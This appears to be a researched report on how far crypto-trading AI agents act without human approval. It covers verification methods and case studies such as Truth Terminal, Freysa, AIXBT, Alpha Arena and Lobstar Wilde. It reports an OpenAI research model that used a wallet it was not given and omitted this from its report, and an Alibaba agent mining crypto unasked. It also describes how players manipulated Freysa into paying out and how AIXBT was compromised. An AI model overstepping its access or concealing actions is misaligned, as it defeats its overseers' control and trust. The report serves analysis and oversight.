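Public wallets were also more common among projects that had raised money by selling tokens, because buyers wanted to see the treasury. Four projects, Axal, Giza, TrueNorth and Surf, worked through individual users' wallets and had no public treasury to inspect. Giza reported 30,000 agents and about $6.9 million under management, more than any other project in the sample with a published figure, but outsiders could check very little of what it did.

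Jin and colleagues studied a much larger group and faced the same limitation. They sampled 605 wallets linked to registered agent identities that advertised an MCP service, and found that 445 had sent at least one successful transaction between 1 January and 1 August 2026. They selected transactions by the sending wallet, so they could tell which wallets were active but not who was using them. Some of the wallets may not have been meant for an agent, because when the registry listed no separate agent wallet, the researchers used the address of the identity's owner, which could be a person's everyday account.

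The registry follows ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for identifying agents. Xia and colleagues describe the standard as having three registries, for identity, reputation and validation. A smart contract could use them to learn that an address belongs to a registered agent, but not whether a person had just used that agent's key. Mao and colleagues claim in *SoK* that the standard lets contracts distinguish transactions initiated by people from those initiated by agents. That would solve much of the problem, but it doesn't fit other descriptions of the standard, including the one by Xia and colleagues.

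### A deployment without approvals

DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day trading event on Base in February and March 2026, offers much clearer evidence of agents acting without approval. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), whose company, DX Research Group, ran the event, describe it in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*. Users put real ether into 3,505 vaults, each with its own agent. The agents traded 12 memecoins, tokens that people buy mostly as a joke or a gamble. Users could not place ordinary buy or sell orders, so by design none of those trades had human approval.

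The program called the model about 12 to 15 times an hour for each agent, and each time the model had to buy, sell or do nothing. The event produced 7.5 million calls and roughly 300,000 blockchain actions, an average of about 86 per vault. Under Mao and colleagues' definition, these were autonomous financial agents. At ten actions a minute, around the clock, employees could not plausibly have chosen the trades by hand. An ordinary trading bot could trade as often, though, so outsiders depend on the company's logs to show that a language model chose them.

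Users still had a great deal of influence. They set five sliders, for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding period and diversification, and wrote a strategy in plain language. They could also pause the agent or have its holdings sold. The activity slider alone raised the share of calls that led to a trade from 2.8% at its lowest setting to 16.8% at its highest. Users who wrote a detailed strategy with conditions for selling had made part of the trading decision in advance.

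Rules outside the model also limited what it could do. Code rejected trades that were too large or involved tokens not on the list. The agent's software used a key that could submit swaps but could not withdraw money, change the user's settings or call arbitrary contracts. Users could still lose money on bad trades, but nobody could use the key to send the vault's money elsewhere directly.

The number of autonomous trading agents depends on whether the count includes those using simulated money, as the company's next system shows. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, reports on 500 to 599 agents that users created between June and August 2026, of which 91 to 117 were active at any one time. The agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price and have no expiry date. Most used simulated money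 at live prices, and only six of the 19 users in the real-money group had trades recorded.

In these logs, one agent trading without human review opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and it was still citing the old text three weeks later. A person approving each trade might have noticed. The user could have stopped the agent at any time, but first had to learn that something was wrong.

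Both DX papers come from the company that ran the agents, so the failures they report are more credible than the successes. The event was also unusual in having a fixed list of tokens, one model and a rule against manual trading. It shows that thousands of agents can trade without approval, but it gives little evidence of how often people choose to let them.

### What evidence would settle it?

Yu and colleagues propose a standard called verifiable autonomous execution, which requires that an outside observer be able to tell whether the agent's declared logic, a human operator or some other program initiated a transaction. Publishing a wallet address isn't enough. None of the ten projects met the standard on the evidence the researchers could find, though the researchers present it as a goal for later systems, not a requirement for the first ones.

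An autonomous agent can fail this standard because the standard requires proof of autonomy. A privately run agent might trade for months without human involvement, and its operator might have no way to prove it. Several kinds of evidence would help, but each covers only part of the process from decision to payment.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published configuration | The model, instructions and tools that the operator says the agent uses | Whether the running agent matches it |
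| Execution logs | Which prompt and answer preceded each transaction | Whether the operator altered or omitted entries |
| Attestation from a TEE | Which code the protected processor loaded | Who gave that code its instructions |
| Proof of a model's response | That a particular provider returned a particular answer | Whether the operator discarded other answers |
| Permissions visible on the blockchain | What a given key may do | Whether software or a person used the key |

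A published configuration is most useful for showing what an agent can't do. For example, an ElizaOS agent without a trading plug-in can't swap tokens through one. Publication still seems unusual, since Xia and colleagues found public code for only three of 20 projects, and an operator can publish one file and run another.

Logs show how agents made their decisions. Barton and colleagues recorded each prompt, the model's reasoning, its chosen action, the result of the safety checks and the outcome on the blockchain. In tests before the event, these logs revealed a fault that no ledger would show, which was that agents cited nonexistent rules, such as "Hierarchy rule #2", in 57% of their decisions to sell. Changes to the instructions cut this to 3%. But an outside reader has to trust whoever kept the log. An operator could reduce this problem by publishing a fingerprint of each entry before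 the trade. Later edits would then be detectable, but the operator could still enter a false record.

A processor with a trusted execution environment can produce an attestation, a signed statement containing a fingerprint of the code it has loaded. An observer can compare that fingerprint with one calculated from published source code. If they match and the processor's design is sound, the operator has not secretly substituted another program.

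Attestation can also make manual signing much harder. If the wallet's key exists only inside the protected environment, an employee can't copy it to a laptop and trade by hand. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) describes Shade agents, which run in these environments on the NEAR blockchain. The blockchain checks their code so that unapproved code can't pass as a valid agent. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) claims that Eliza's integration with Phala, a network of processors that provide such environments, makes an agent's actions verifiable when it carries them out.

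That claim is reasonable for the execution but does not cover the decision, because attested code can still take orders from a person. Suppose an agent's published code reads messages from its operator's Telegram account and follows them. The operator types "buy 500 dollars of this token now", the model turns the message into a swap, and the protected key signs it. The attestation is genuine, but a human chose the trade. A person could also direct trades through an outside file of instructions that the program loads each morning, if the fingerprint doesn't cover that file.

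An observer would therefore need to read the code for every way a person could influence it, and have a record of what came in through those channels. The observer would also need to know who can replace the code, because an operator who can approve a new version can add a channel for orders later, and the next attestation will correctly report the new fingerprint.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) compares seven platforms for "autonomous" agents and finds that none makes an agent fully independent of its host, the party that controls the machine the agent runs on. A dishonest host can swap the model, change its inputs, or invent or suppress its answers. Four of the platforms, including GAME, leave execution under the operator's control. ElizaOS does somewhat better because it has an optional protected environment and an experimental tool for proving where web data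 came from.

Their own system asks an agent's developer to declare its model, tools and proof methods in an identity document. Each output comes with evidence that an observer can check against the document. For models that a company such as Anthropic runs on its own servers, the system uses "Web Proofs". In these, a third party called a notary takes part in the encrypted connection between the host and the model provider and vouches for the exchange without reading it.

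VeriTrade is a test agent that reads prices and betting odds, asks Claude Haiku 4.5 for a trading decision and trades on a decentralised exchange. A decision with a Web Proof took 5.8 seconds on average. Sending the request through a proxy in a protected environment took 4.2 seconds but exposed the content to the proxy. A delay of a second or two hardly matters to an agent that trades a few times a day, so speed is a weak reason for offering no proof. The delay grows in long conversations, and by the 32nd message, proving a response took roughly two to seven times as long as an ordinary call for most of the models tested.

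A valid proof still doesn't stop the host from choosing among answers. Suppose that, for a given set of prices, a model says "buy" one time in five. An operator who wants to buy can ask again until it does. With up to ten attempts, the chance of getting at least one "buy" is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89,

or 89%, and the answer that the operator keeps comes with a genuine proof. Models do vary this much in practice. When Barton and colleagues put the same trading situation to models three times, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models did so in about 90 to 95%. The models had to trade in that test, which probably increased the variation, and the results come from the company's internal report.

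Grigor and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They claim to have authenticated individual outputs, and leave independence from the host as a goal for future work because the host can also delay answers or reuse old proofs. A log of every call, including discarded ones, would help if the host could not make calls outside it.

Outsiders can check the permissions of the restricted key in DX Terminal Pro because the vault's contract on the blockchain defines them. Many wallet companies keep the equivalent rules on their own servers. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes this arrangement at Turnkey, a key-management company. A developer can update these rules quickly, but the public can't read them.

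Even a public permission shows only what a key is allowed to do. If a contract lets a key spend 100 dollars a day without the owner's signature, observers still don't know whether a language model, a fixed script or the owner's assistant controls the key. If the contract instead requires the owner's signature on every payment, the agent can't pay without it, though the owner could have given their signing key to another program.

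A convincing case that an agent acts without human approval would need several of these: a key that exists only in a protected environment, public code, and a complete record of inputs and model responses. According to *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, no single system combined identity, proof of the user's intent and secure execution for agent payments as of late 2025.

### Approval rates in 2026 products

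The share of an agent's transactions that a person confirmed one by one would answer the question more directly than any of this. No such approval rate appears to have been published for a crypto agent product on sale in 2026, and neither Jin and colleagues nor Barton and colleagues give one for agents in general.

In some products, the design determines the share of trades that a human approves. It was zero for ordinary trades in DX Terminal Pro, and it should be 100% for a service like TrueNorth that requires approval for each trade. In products with adjustable settings, the approval rate depends on the users. In MetaMask's Guard Mode, a user with a high daily limit and a long list of permitted recipients may rarely get an approval request, while a more cautious user may get one for nearly every payment. MetaMask sends those requests, so it can probably count them.

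A published rate would need to cover both the number of transactions and their value. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 one-cent payments for data without asking, and five $200 transfers that its user approves. The user has approved about 0.5% of the transactions but 99% of the money. A company could quote the first figure to advertise autonomy or the second to reassure a regulator.

Jin and colleagues report that some projects responded to authorisation failures by adding permission checks or confirmation steps, so at least some agents now ask for approval more often. Their data don't show how many users kept those steps switched on. An approval rate would also be more informative alongside the share of requests that users refused, because a user who confirms every request without reading it gives the agent nearly as much freedom as one who has turned the requests off.

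## Who was in control in the best-documented cases?

Outsiders usually can't tell from the ledger who chose a payment, but a few operators have publicly described what happened to their agents, and reporters have added some details. Five cases are documented well enough to compare who chose the actions, who held the key, what limit applied, who could stop the agent, and what happened to the money. Many of these details depend on the operator's account, and some operators had a reason to protect a token's reputation.

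### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is a bot that posts pseudo-spiritual messages on X. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* traces it to Infinite Backrooms, a project by the developer Andy Ayrey in which two AI instances talk endlessly about the meaning of existence. Marc Andreessen sent the bot a one-time grant of $50,000 in bitcoin after an exchange with it in July 2024, according to The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin*.

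In October 2024, someone issued a memecoin called GOAT on Solana, and Truth Terminal endorsed it. Within about a week, the bot's wallet held more than $500,000 in crypto. IQ.wiki, an online crypto encyclopedia, puts the wallet's later value above $832,000, including 1.93 million GOAT. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, treat Truth Terminal as the most famous example of an agent that transacts in crypto on its own.

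The model wrote the posts, but Ayrey approved them for posting, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, which therefore calls the label "AI agent memecoin" only half true. The endorsement of GOAT may well have been the model's idea, but the public saw it only because Ayrey approved it. He also controlled the money. In a post that IQ.wiki quotes, he wrote, "The wallet of truth_terminal is managed by me", and said he would transfer it to a legal entity.

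Buyers of GOAT cared who was in control but had no way to check. When a typo appeared in one of the bot's posts, some of them suspected that a person had written it, and the token lost half its price in a day, according to BeInCrypto. Ayrey replied that language models make typos too, and the price partly recovered. His answer was plausible, but it addressed only who wrote the posts. Even if a model writes everything an account publishes, a person may still choose which posts to publish.

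Ayrey also decided what to sell. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* reports that Ayrey sold the bot's holdings of another memecoin privately, on condition that the buyer held the tokens "responsibly". Yu and colleagues put the assets under Truth Terminal's management at $17,485 by the end of November 2025. Falling prices, sales or a different choice of wallets could explain the drop from $832,000, but no published account reconciles the two figures. The researchers also found no blockchain address that would let them verify the bot's trades.

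On this evidence, Truth Terminal was a chatbot whose developer, Ayrey, ran a wallet on its behalf. It does not meet Mao and colleagues' definition of an autonomous financial agent, because the model could not make a payment without him.

### Freysa

Freysa's developers gave their model a tool that could transfer the whole prize pool to a player, then invited the public to get the model to use it. The game opened on 22 November 2024. Players paid a fee in ether to send the model a message, and 70% of each losing player's fee went into the pool. According to Bitcoinist's *Only In Crypto*, the model's only instruction was not to transfer money under any circumstances.

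The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reported on 29 November that a player had won. The prize was 13.19 ether, worth about $47,000. Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, values it at around $45,000 and says a message cost $444.36 at the end of the game. At that price, a player needed about a 1% chance of success to break even.

In total, 195 players sent 482 messages, so the instruction held 481 times and failed once. That is a success rate of 99.8%, and it still cost the entire pool. If every message had an independent chance of 1 in 482 of getting the money, the chance that at least one of 482 messages would succeed is

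1 − (1 − 1/482)⁴⁸² ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. The real attempts were not independent, because players could study the model's instructions and the source code, both of which the developers had published. Willison distrusts such contests when the instructions are secret, and the openness makes Freysa the easiest of the five cases to examine.

The model released the prize, and no person had to confirm the payment. The only limit on the model was an instruction in its prompt, which is the weakest place to put one, although the game could lose no more than the pool held. The developers ran the application and could presumably have switched it off, but that would have broken their promise to players who had already paid.

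Freysa is weak evidence about ordinary agents in one respect, because its operators expected someone to win and the money came at least partly from players' fees. Attackers of a working payment agent would also have less information, but they would not have to pay up to $444 per attempt. By the time of The Block's *Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans*, people had won every round, including the later games, for a total of more than $80,000. The article is an email interview with the agent, with the developers relaying its answers.

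### AIXBT

AIXBT, the social media commentator launched through Virtuals, lost about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000, in March 2025 after an outsider got into its operators' control panel. According to the maintainer, as reported in Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, the intruder used the panel to queue two replies, and the payment followed. The maintainer insisted that nobody had tricked the model.

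The agent's posts contradicted the maintainer. In one, it wrote that it "got baited into sending 55.5 ETH to anon", and in another it put the loss at only 30 ether. After the maintainer's statement, the account stopped describing itself as baited and promised better security after a server migration. The posts are poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can report such events only from the information its program gives it, and the wrong total suggests that this one had no reliable record of the theft.

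The maintainer knew more, but he also had a reason to prefer his version. A stolen login is embarrassing but can be fixed in a week, whereas a model that strangers can persuade to give away money would undermine the product. Secondary accounts also disagree about which explanation is right. Marino and Juels call the incident a command injection, an attack that gets a system to run an outsider's commands. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* said that nobody had yet published a detailed technical breakdown, and suggested that the attacker might have both manipulated the agent and gained control of part of its operations. The OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, also combines the two explanations, but its summary is AI-generated and adds no independent evidence.

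The accounts are compatible if the program treated whatever came through the panel as coming from the operators. In that case, the intruder didn't need to persuade the model, because the model, or the code around it, did what it would have done for its owners. The breach was a failure of ordinary account security. The loss was so large because the software was allowed to send 55 ether, apparently with no cap and no person checking. An approval step would have helped only if it took place outside the panel.

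The money came from what the team called a simulation wallet. The team used it to build model portfolios, but it held real ether. Yu and colleagues later classed AIXBT as an adviser that does not execute trades autonomously. That may be accurate for its normal work, but in March 2025 its software was able to send $100,000 to a stranger. An agent's usual job is therefore a poor guide to how much damage its permissions allow.

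The operators could stop the agent. They changed keys and upgraded security, but the ether was gone. The team said the loss would not affect development.

### Alpha Arena

The AI lab Nof1 set up Alpha Arena to find out whether language models can trade with minimal guidance. Its developers thought fixed tests had lost much of their value because models had seen the answers in training. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* says the lab gave leading models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid "with zero human intervention". The models received numerical market data and the same prompts.

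The first season ran for just over two weeks and ended on 3 November 2025. ForkLog reports these balances from Nof1's founder, Jay Zhang.

| Model | Final balance | Change from $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the six accounts fell from $60,000 to $42,298, a loss of about 30%. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives a slightly larger loss for OpenAI's model, 63%, but the same number of losing accounts, four of the six. It also reports that Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini shorted (bet on falling prices) more often than the others, while Claude rarely did.

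These losses came from the models' trading decisions, not from theft, and each model could lose only the money in its own account. Nof1 designed the experiment, supplied the capital, wrote the prompts, chose the exchange and decided when the season ended. It presumably also controlled the accounts and could have stopped any model at any time.

Nof1 claimed zero intervention, but Yu and colleagues could not confirm this from the public trades. Nof1 had less motive to interfere than a project with a token to sell, since it was trading its own money and a secret human trader would have spoiled its experiment. The poor results also make undisclosed help unlikely.

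The ranking of the models is less reliable than the finding that they traded. Each model had one run in one short stretch of the market, and models' trading choices vary so much from one call to the next that a second season might well have ranked them differently. The general result fits other work. Yu and colleagues cite a benchmark in which most language-model agents failed, over four months, to beat buying and holding the shares in the Dow Jones index. They also cite a theoretical argument that trading from a public wallet lets others anticipate the trades and profit from them, which would have handicapped every model in the contest.

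### Lobstar Wilde

In the best-documented case of 2026, an agent gave away far more than it had planned to send. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent, Lobstar Wilde, as a personal experiment with the open-source assistant OpenClaw. On 20 February 2026 he announced that he had given it a wallet with $50,000 worth of SOL, and told it to reach $1 million and make no mistakes. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the agent also had access to trading services, an X account and files it could rewrite to shape its own long-term identity. Pash later explained that he had focused more on giving it desires and autonomy than on guardrails.

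Strangers soon issued a memecoin, LOBSTAR, named after the agent, and assigned 5% of the supply to its wallet, which also received the coin's trading fees. The agent began sending small amounts of LOBSTAR to people who asked for help on X. When one of them asked for 4 SOL for a relative's medical treatment, the agent sent him its entire holding of about 53 million tokens.

Pash published a technical explanation afterwards, which SolanaFloor summarises:

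1. An over-long tool name caused an error that crashed the agent's session before the program could save its recent memory.
2. Pash restarted the agent. Its identity files and long-term notes survived, but the conversation that recorded its wallet balance, and where the tokens had come from, did not.
3. To answer the request, the agent bought a small amount of LOBSTAR, as it had done before.
4. It checked its balance, saw 52 million tokens and treated all of them as the new purchase.
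5. It transferred the whole balance.

The intended gift was worth about $300 to $320, but the agent sent roughly 1,400 times that amount. A few lines of ordinary code could have prevented this by recording the balance before the purchase and subtracting it from the balance afterwards. At that day's prices, the difference would have been around 37,000 tokens.

The size of the loss depends on how one values a coin that few people trade. SolanaFloor and OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) put the transfer at about $441,000, ForkLog at about $250,000, and Marino and Juels at $450,000. The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes and reportedly got around $40,000, because there were too few buyers for so many tokens at once. That $40,000 is the best estimate of what the tokens could have sold for that afternoon.

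Pash wrote that the oversight had cost real money, though the lost tokens were a gift from strangers and not part of his $50,000. The publicity drove up trading in LOBSTAR, and by the end of the weekend the wallet reportedly held more than $300,000, mostly because of fees and renewed interest. Some traders wondered whether the episode was a stunt. The ledger records the transfer and the sale, but only Pash has explained the cause. His account is more credible for being so specific, since someone staging a stunt would hardly need to invent a bug involving the length of a tool's name.

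No person approved the transfer, and none of the accounts of the incident mentions a spending limit. The agent could get payments signed from the wallet Pash had given it, and Pash could restart it or shut it down. The stranger's message prompted the gift, but nothing suggests he had asked for more than 4 SOL.

### A wallet that nobody gave the agent

In all five cases, people had deliberately given the software access to money or, with Truth Terminal, kept the wallet themselves. By contrast, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an internal OpenAI research model used a wallet without permission. The model had to update a crypto trading app and test it on Sepolia, a practice version of Ethereum. It had no funds for the transaction fees and could not get free test tokens, so it spent some from that wallet.

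The tokens had little real-world value, so "robbed" overstates the harm, but the control problem is still real. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's agent ran out of crypto while completing a task* says the model's reasoning considered whether this was ethical and concluded that it was acceptable, and that its report on the finished job didn't mention it. OpenAI discovered it three months later, on 25 September, while reviewing the activity of older models. It has since blocked internet access in similar tests and added monitoring.

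A spending limit on the agent's own wallet would not have helped here, because the agent was using someone else's. The incident is not in the comparison below because no real money moved. Marino and Juels mention a related case in which researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had begun mining cryptocurrency without being told to.

### The five cases compared

| | Truth Terminal | Freysa | AIXBT | Alpha Arena | Lobstar Wilde |
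|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the action? | The model wrote posts; Ayrey approved them and managed the money | The model | An intruder, through the operators' panel | The models, under Nof1's prompts | The model |
| Who held the key? | Ayrey | The developers' application could sign | The operators' software could sign | Presumably Nof1 | The agent's software could sign |
| What limit applied? | Ayrey's judgement | An instruction in the prompt; the size of the pool | None reported | $10,000 per model | None reported |
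| Who could stop it? | Ayrey | The developers | The operators | Nof1 | Pash |
| What happened to the money? | Rose above $832,000; $17,485 under management in late 2025 | A player won about $47,000 | About $100,000 stolen | $60,000 became $42,298 | Tokens valued at $250,000–450,000 given away; recipient got about $40,000 |
| Did a person approve each payment? | Yes, in effect | No | No sign of it | No, according to Nof1 | No |
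| Main source of the loss | No single loss identified | The model's choice | Account security | The models' trades | The model's error after a software crash |

Of the five, only Truth Terminal, which did the most to popularise the idea of an AI with its own fortune, had a person in the loop throughout. The other four could move money without anyone confirming each payment, so execution autonomy existed in practice, on a small scale, from late 2024.

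Three of the losses came from what a model did, but the failures and their remedies differ. Freysa's model broke a rule that a check outside the prompt could have enforced. The models in Alpha Arena followed their rules but made bad bets, and only a smaller stake or a better trader would have reduced the losses. Lobstar Wilde's model misread its balance. A cap valued in dollars should have blocked that transfer, since even the $40,000 the recipient obtained was more than 100 times the intended gift. A cap like Circle's would not have blocked it, because it counts only Circle's dollar and euro stablecoins.

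If the maintainer is right, the AIXBT theft could have happened without a mistake by the model. Companies lost money through stolen logins long before language models, and the same precautions apply: a separate login for payments, and a low payment cap that no one can change from the everyday control panel.

Five famous cases can't show how often such things happen. Their details are public largely because each case attracted an audience through a token, a prize or a contest. If a private agent lost its owner's savings through the same kind of memory fault, the only trace would probably be an ordinary-looking transfer on the ledger.

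## What do counts of agents, tokens and identities measure?

Projects and analysts usually quote totals for crypto agents as a whole, such as agents launched, the value of agent tokens, identities in a public registry or stars on GitHub. A person or an ordinary script can add to any of these totals, and none shows whether software sent a payment without approval.

### Agents launched

The figure of more than 17,000 agents on Virtuals by September 2025 counts launches. Each launch creates an NFT, a wallet and a token, which can exist without a working agent and remain on the ledger even if the creator abandons the project. The total therefore shows that launching was easy and that many people thought it worth trying.

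The number of Virtuals agents that trade is unknown. Yu and colleagues analysed ten agents that had a known treasury, a token and visible trades. Seven were built on ElizaOS and three on Virtuals. The study wasn't a census, so those three can't be used to estimate what share of the 17,000 Virtuals agents trade.

### Token value

A token's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in circulation. The price comes from recent trades, which may involve only a small part of the supply. The tokens that Lobstar Wilde gave away, for example, sold for a small fraction of their market value.

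The ai16z token reached a market value of $2.72 billion on 9 January 2025, while the project's treasury never held more than $23 million. The ratios below come from the peak values that Yu and colleagues list for six of their ten agents.

| Agent | Framework | Peak token value | Peak treasury | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | ElizaOS | $2,717 million | $22.96 million | 118 |
| Aiccelerate DAO | ElizaOS | $275 million | $171,956 | 1,599 |
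| Vader AI | Virtuals | $142.6 million | $27,470 | 5,193 |
| Axelrod | Virtuals | $22.7 million | $2,244 | 10,112 |
| TOPKEK | ElizaOS | $2.3 million | $1.45 million | 1.6 |
| kotopia | ElizaOS | $1.1 million | $1.07 million | 1.0 |

For comparison, the ratio is below 1 for large DeFi services such as Aave and Uniswap, and between 1 and 3 for listed companies that hold crypto. Yu and colleagues write that Vader AI's ratio exceeded 10,000, but their table gives about 5,200. Both could be right, because the token peaked before the treasury did. If the treasury held only about half of its later maximum when the token peaked, the ratio that day was above 10,000.

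A high ratio shows that buyers were paying for something other than the treasury, such as expected revenue or the chance to resell at a higher price. It doesn't show who managed the treasury. Kotopia's token was worth about as much as its holdings, but that doesn't make kotopia any more or less autonomous than ai16z.

Agent tokens fell by 93% on average from their peaks. SOL fell by 54% from peak to trough over the study period, so the general market decline explains only part of the loss.

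### Token holders

Yu and colleagues also calculated gains and losses for holders of 11 Solana-based agent tokens. By the end of February 2026, 925,323 wallets had a combined loss of $191.7 million. The wallet count equals the sum of the 11 projects' holder counts, so a wallet that held two of the tokens is counted twice. One person can also own several wallets.

The loss was very unevenly spread. The 9,982 holders of Aiccelerate DAO's token lost $16,614 each on average, or about $166 million in total, equivalent to 87% of the net loss. In every project, the median holder lost less than $30. About 28% of wallets made money, and the top 1% of those winners made 81.4% of all gains.

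Some of the losses may be smaller than they look, because the researchers worked from daily balances, which don't distinguish a purchase from a gift. A wallet that received free tokens when they traded at $1, and still held them at 5 cents, would appear to have lost 95 cents on each. The peak in holders' combined gains is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as $3.85 billion in one passage and $2.4 billion in others. It also says that ai16z's holders alone were up $2.45 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the lower total unless the other ten groups together gained nothing.

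These figures are good evidence of speculation but have little to do with autonomy. Holders of GOAT, the token associated with Truth Terminal, did best of the 11 groups and were still $24.1 million ahead, even though Andy Ayrey managed the bot's wallet himself.

### How many "AI agent tokens" belong to agents?

Totals for the whole sector include many projects that aren't agents. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated with data to 1 September 2026, counts 979 tokens worth $16.03 billion in CoinGecko's AI categories. The survey could classify 855 of them. Infrastructure projects, which include general blockchains such as NEAR Protocol and Internet Computer, held 75.9% of the classified value. Another 87 tokens had descriptions that mentioned neither AI nor agents.

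The number of tokens is also a poor measure of growth. Of 275 tokens that had a market value in April 2025, 195 were still trading 17 months later, but the group's combined value had fallen from $18.05 billion to $11.48 billion. Most of the loss came from tokens that survived at lower prices. New tokens kept appearing, and the median token in September 2026 had a market value of $234,397.

### Registered identities

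The identity registry of the ERC-8004 standard, which Jin and colleagues call EIP-8004, should give a better count of agents than a list of tokens. The registry went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and soon spread to other networks.

Registering an agent under Ethereum's *ERC 8004* takes one call to a smart contract, which creates an NFT that serves as the agent's identity. The registrant normally supplies a link to a registration file that describes the agent and lists its services, but can leave the link blank. The contract doesn't check whether a program exists, uses a language model or can spend money. It doesn't require a deposit either, so the main cost is the network's fee.

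Software can also create many identities in one transaction. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found that 446 such transactions created 15,607 of the 32,343 identities on Ethereum, with up to 182 in one.

Three research teams have counted the identities on different dates.

| | 13 May 2026 | 3 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Xiong and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
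| Networks covered | 3 | 26 | 16 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 238,206 | 324,450 |
| Base | 50,985 | 40,591 | 80,641 |
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 29,172 | 50,657 |
| All networks covered | 173,473 | 386,665 | 530,266 |

The August figures for Base and Ethereum are lower than the May figures, although registrations accumulate. Jin and colleagues took their totals from a public index, while the other teams counted registrations on the blockchains, so the index probably leaves some out.

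By May, 53% of the identities on Ethereum, 37% on Base and 9% on BNB Smart Chain had no registration file. Xiong and colleagues found that only 3% of identities on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. That is roughly 12,000 of 173,473 identities, or 7%. They describe the services as live in their abstract, but their test only required the file to list one.

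The agents' descriptions are no more reliable, and they don't show that BNB Smart Chain has tens of thousands of trading agents. On that network, 91.2% of identities with a usable description advertised trading or other DeFi functions, but two templates accounted for 85.2% of those identities, and very few identities on the network listed any service.

Shen and colleagues describe two ways the count becomes inflated. On BNB Smart Chain, 264,877 addresses registered an average of 1.2 agents each. This fits airdrop farming, in which people open many wallets hoping a project will later give free tokens to early users. On Avalanche, 54 addresses registered an average of 33.5 agents each. A limit per address would curb the second practice but not the first, because a farmer can open another wallet.

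Many identities from one address can also have an ordinary explanation, since platforms can register identities for their customers without running the agents themselves. An account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them to different addresses.

### Feedback about agents

ERC-8004 also has a reputation registry, where an agent's clients can leave a score. Jin and colleagues found 0.049 feedback records per identity on BNB Smart Chain, about one for every 20 identities, and 10.32 per identity on Base. Few of the records contain any evidence of a customer, so the difference doesn't show that agents on Base have far more customers.

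Xiong and colleagues found that 99.3% of feedback on Base included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had made a USDC transfer of the type that x402 payments use. The registry stops an agent's owner from rating the agent, but the owner can get around this by opening another wallet. The median review on Base cost $0.0027.

Coordinated groups probably wrote much of the feedback. The researchers flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first coins, directly or through other wallets, from the same source. They flagged 90.6% of reviewers on Base, and removing those reviewers' feedback left 86.8% of rated agents there with none. A shared source of funds is weaker evidence of coordination than a shared owner, since one service may fund wallets for many unrelated people. But the lack of payment records also suggests coordination.

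The average score is also easy to change. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. The contract accepts such numbers because the standard sets no scale. Some reviewers enter marks out of 100, while others enter 1 for "yes" or a sum in dollars. The standard leaves it to other services to filter the ratings, and Xiong and colleagues found that these defences don't yet solve the problem.

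A third registry, for validation, could hold stronger evidence, such as an attestation from a TEE. Ethereum defines only the registry's interface and leaves others to decide how to check an agent's work. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers only identities and feedback because the validation registry had no meaningful content yet. Xiong and colleagues found no working validation registry on the three networks they studied. Even a full validation registry would mainly show whether an agent had done its work properly, and a person could still have approved each payment.

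### Wallets that have sent transactions

Jin and colleagues' sample of 605 wallets comes closer to measuring activity, and 73.6% of those wallets had sent a transaction in 2026. The sample covers only identities that advertise an MCP service, which are 5.4% of the registry (20,922 of 386,665). It therefore can't support an estimate for the whole registry, which at the same rate would have about 284,000 active agents.

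| Network | Sampled wallets | Active wallets | Transactions per active wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celo | 188 | 76 (40%) | 499 |
| Base | 184 | 157 (85%) | 224 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 233 | 212 (91%) | 67 |

A wallet counted as active if it made at least one successful transaction during the months the researchers checked. The registry opened in that period, so an owner who registered an agent from their own wallet made that wallet count as active by registering. This may have happened often, because an agent's payment address is the owner's address until the owner sets another.

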